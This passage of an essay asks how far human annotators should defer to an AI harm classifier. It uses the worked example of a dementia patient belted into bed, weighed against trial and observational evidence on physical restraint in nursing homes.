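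However, having raters click an answer does not guarantee that their judgments are independent. More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen.

The difference between 1% and 80% matters a great deal for a majority vote. Suppose five annotators label each case, and each of them copies the same chatbot with probability p. The chance that at least three of them do so is:

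10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is about 0.001% at p = 0.01, so the chatbot would almost never determine the label. It rises to 94% at p = 0.8, where the chatbot would determine most of the "human" labels.

Developers can reduce the risk with little effort by recording people's verdicts before showing them any score. Asking annotators not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use in a group of 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked to avoid it. But the request depends on goodwill, since workers who break such rules rarely lose money. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had reached a payment decision in studies that clearly prohibited AI, and the workers were paid for all 60.

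Pretraining is harder to guard against because pretraining text already contains many judgments about harm. Hossain and colleagues mention shared pretraining data as a possible reason why models make the same mistakes, though their experiments did not identify the cause. Pretraining can also make two sources look independent when they are not. If the text includes a medical guideline, the model may simply repeat the guideline's conclusion, and a developer who then cites the guideline to support the model has counted the same evidence twice. Developers can avoid this by testing the model on outcomes that occurred after its training data ended, since no training text could have reported them.

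### A belt at night

Suppose 20 care-home nurses read about an 85-year-old woman with dementia. Every night, staff fasten a belt around her so that she can't get out of bed and fall. Eighteen nurses call the belt protective, but a classifier trained on other people's judgments gives its use a harm score of 0.9.

The case is invented, but the nurses' reasoning is common. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites a 2004 study of Dutch nursing homes, in which preventing falls and injuries was the reason for restraining 80% of the residents who were restrained. The nurses' verdict includes a factual claim, that the belt prevents falls, and a judgment that preventing falls is worth the woman's loss of freedom.

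The developers should first ask the nurses which labels they consider reasonable. If most accept "harmful" as well as "protective", the classifier has hardly contradicted them.

The classifier can be checked against anchors, which are cases people already agree on. The score should fall if the belt is a seat belt in a car, and rise if staff use the belt to punish the woman for shouting. If the seat belt also gets 0.9, the classifier is probably reacting to the idea of strapping someone down. Passing both tests wouldn't yet give the nurses a reason to change their minds, because they would already agree with the classifier about both cases.

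To check stability, the developers then retrain the classifier with annotators from other countries, which could matter because practice varies so much. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* reports restraint rates from 1.9% in the United States to 84.5% in Spain, although some studies count bed rails as restraints and others do not. *The Effect of a Restraint Reduction Program on Physical Restraint Rates* reports that stricter rules cut the rate in American long-term care facilities from 28% to 37% of residents to about 5% by 2007. People who grew up with belts as a normal part of care may judge them more leniently. If a version trained on Spanish labels scored the case at 0.2, the original 0.9 would mainly reflect the choice of annotators. If every version scored it above 0.8, the nurses could still be right, because all the annotators might have reacted to how unpleasant a belt sounds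 without knowing whether it works.

**Evidence with different sources of error.** Records of falls do not depend on anyone's opinion of belts, but they are easy to misread. *Prevalence, Risk Factors and Outcomes Associated with Physical Restraint* followed medical patients in hospital for four years. Of the restrained patients, 22.5% fell, compared with 2.7% of the others. This is weaker support for the classifier than it appears, because only 46 of the 174 restrained patients who fell did so after staff had applied the restraint. In most cases the fall came first and may well have been the reason for the restraint.

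A fairer comparison looks only at people whom staff would be likely to restrain. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites a 1996 study that made this comparison in nursing homes and found no lower risk of falls or injuries among restrained residents. But staff still decided whom to restrain, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

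Trials avoid most of this problem by assigning whole homes to a programme for reducing restraint or to ordinary care, usually at random. Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* reviewed 11 studies with 19,003 participants. The most successful programmes changed a home's policy and trained some of the staff to support the others. They gave these results, where a relative risk of 0.54 means that the outcome was 46% less common than in the other homes:

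| Outcome | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in any restraint | Relative risk 0.86 | Moderate |
| Residents in a belt | Relative risk 0.54 | Moderate |
| Falls and injuries from falls | Little or no difference | Low |
| Drugs to modify behaviour | Little or no difference | Moderate |
| Quality of life (one study) | Little or no difference | High |

If belts prevented many falls, removing nearly half of them should have led to more falls, unless the new policy also made residents safer in some other way. Staff do not seem to have replaced the belts with sedatives.

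The trials are a weaker test than they appear, because most residents' care did not change. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that the number of residents under any kind of restraint dropped from 274 to 236 per 1,000, a difference of 38. Suppose 400 in 1,000 residents would fall during a trial anyway, and a quarter of the 38 also have a fall that a restraint would have prevented. The total would rise only to about 410. With 3,849 residents split evenly between two groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 16 per 1,000, and more after allowing for differences between homes, so the trials could easily have missed the extra falls.

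The same dilution weakens the evidence against the classifier. If belts make residents miserable, quality of life should have improved when homes removed the belts. Average quality of life barely changed, but most of the residents included in the average had never worn a belt.

**An explanation of the nurses' mistake.** The nurses could reasonably reply that they have seen belts work. The hospital figures suggest how they could have got that impression even if belts do nothing. About 128 of the restrained patients who fell did so only before the restraint, and 46 fell afterwards. To someone on the ward, it would look as though the restraint had prevented most of the falls. But staff tend to restrain patients at their worst, when they have just fallen or are very confused, and many of these patients would have fallen less in the following days anyway.

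Researchers could test this explanation by showing one group of nurses the records of residents who had a bad week and then recovered with a belt, and showing a second group those records along with the records of residents who recovered without one. If only the second group stops crediting the belt, the explanation passes the test. A better test would ask nurses to predict which residents will fall after a home stops using belts. If their predictions are no better than those based on each resident's medical history, their experience has not taught them whom a belt protects.

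**Further predictions.** The classifier gives only a score, so someone has to work out what else should be true if the score is right. Cochrane mentions that lying still for long periods may make people less able to walk and so more likely to fall, and that restraint may also cause pressure ulcers, incontinence, fear and anger. In *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints*, Haut, Köpke and colleagues (2009) note that the evidence for such effects comes from observational studies and case reports, which can be misleading, as the hospital study shows.

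A useful prediction would therefore be about a trial that has not happened yet. For example, the prediction could be that residents who stop wearing a belt will walk better after three months and have fewer pressure ulcers than similar residents who keep wearing one. The nurses' view implies that the residents who stop will break more hips.

**A theory of harm.** On the account that compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, whether the belt harms the woman depends on the alternative. The belt could be better than leaving her to get up alone in the dark, but worse than a plan based on her own risks, which might include exercise or a change of medicine. *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in care facilities* found that programmes of this type probably reduce the risk of falling by about 9%, although the result was also compatible with no effect.

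The theory must also say whether confinement is bad in itself, which no record of falls or pressure ulcers could settle. Suppose the woman sleeps soundly and never notices the belt. The belt has not harmed her if harm consists only of bad experiences, but it may have if she has an interest in being free to get up.

### When should the nurses yield?

The classifier's score should not change the nurses' minds at any stage, though it may give them a reason to look at the evidence. The score adds even less if the classifier's training text included the Cochrane review, because the score may only reflect that review's conclusion.

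The nurses should stop saying that the belt protects the woman once the trials have failed to show a benefit and the explanation of the nurses' experience has passed its test. The trials alone would not be quite enough, because their evidence on falls has low certainty and the nurses have seen thousands of nights on the ward. But that experience no longer supports the nurses' claim if people would have the same impression of belts whether or not belts worked.

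It takes little more to show that the belt is harmful. Suppose the woman wakes, wants to go to the toilet and cannot get up. The nurses would presumably agree that this is bad for her, and accepted it only because they thought the belt kept her safe. Without that benefit, even a modest drawback makes the belt harmful by their own standards.

The nurses may also have meant something else by "protective". Interviews cited in *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs* show that staff also restrain residents to control dangerous behaviour and to stop them from pulling out catheters or feeding tubes. Evidence about falls would not show that a nurse was wrong if they were thinking of a feeding tube. To test that nurse's judgment, researchers would have to compare belts with other ways of protecting the tube.

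A trial could also show that the nurses were right. It would have to include only residents who, like this woman, cannot stand safely but keep trying to get up, and randomly assign them to a belt or the best alternative care. If the residents without belts broke clearly more hips, and the belts did not do as much harm in other ways, the nurses would have been right about her. The low average effect in the earlier trials would not contradict this, since few of the residents in them were in her situation. If belts prevented fractures but also left residents weaker and more frightened, someone would still have to decide how much of that harm is acceptable to prevent one fracture.
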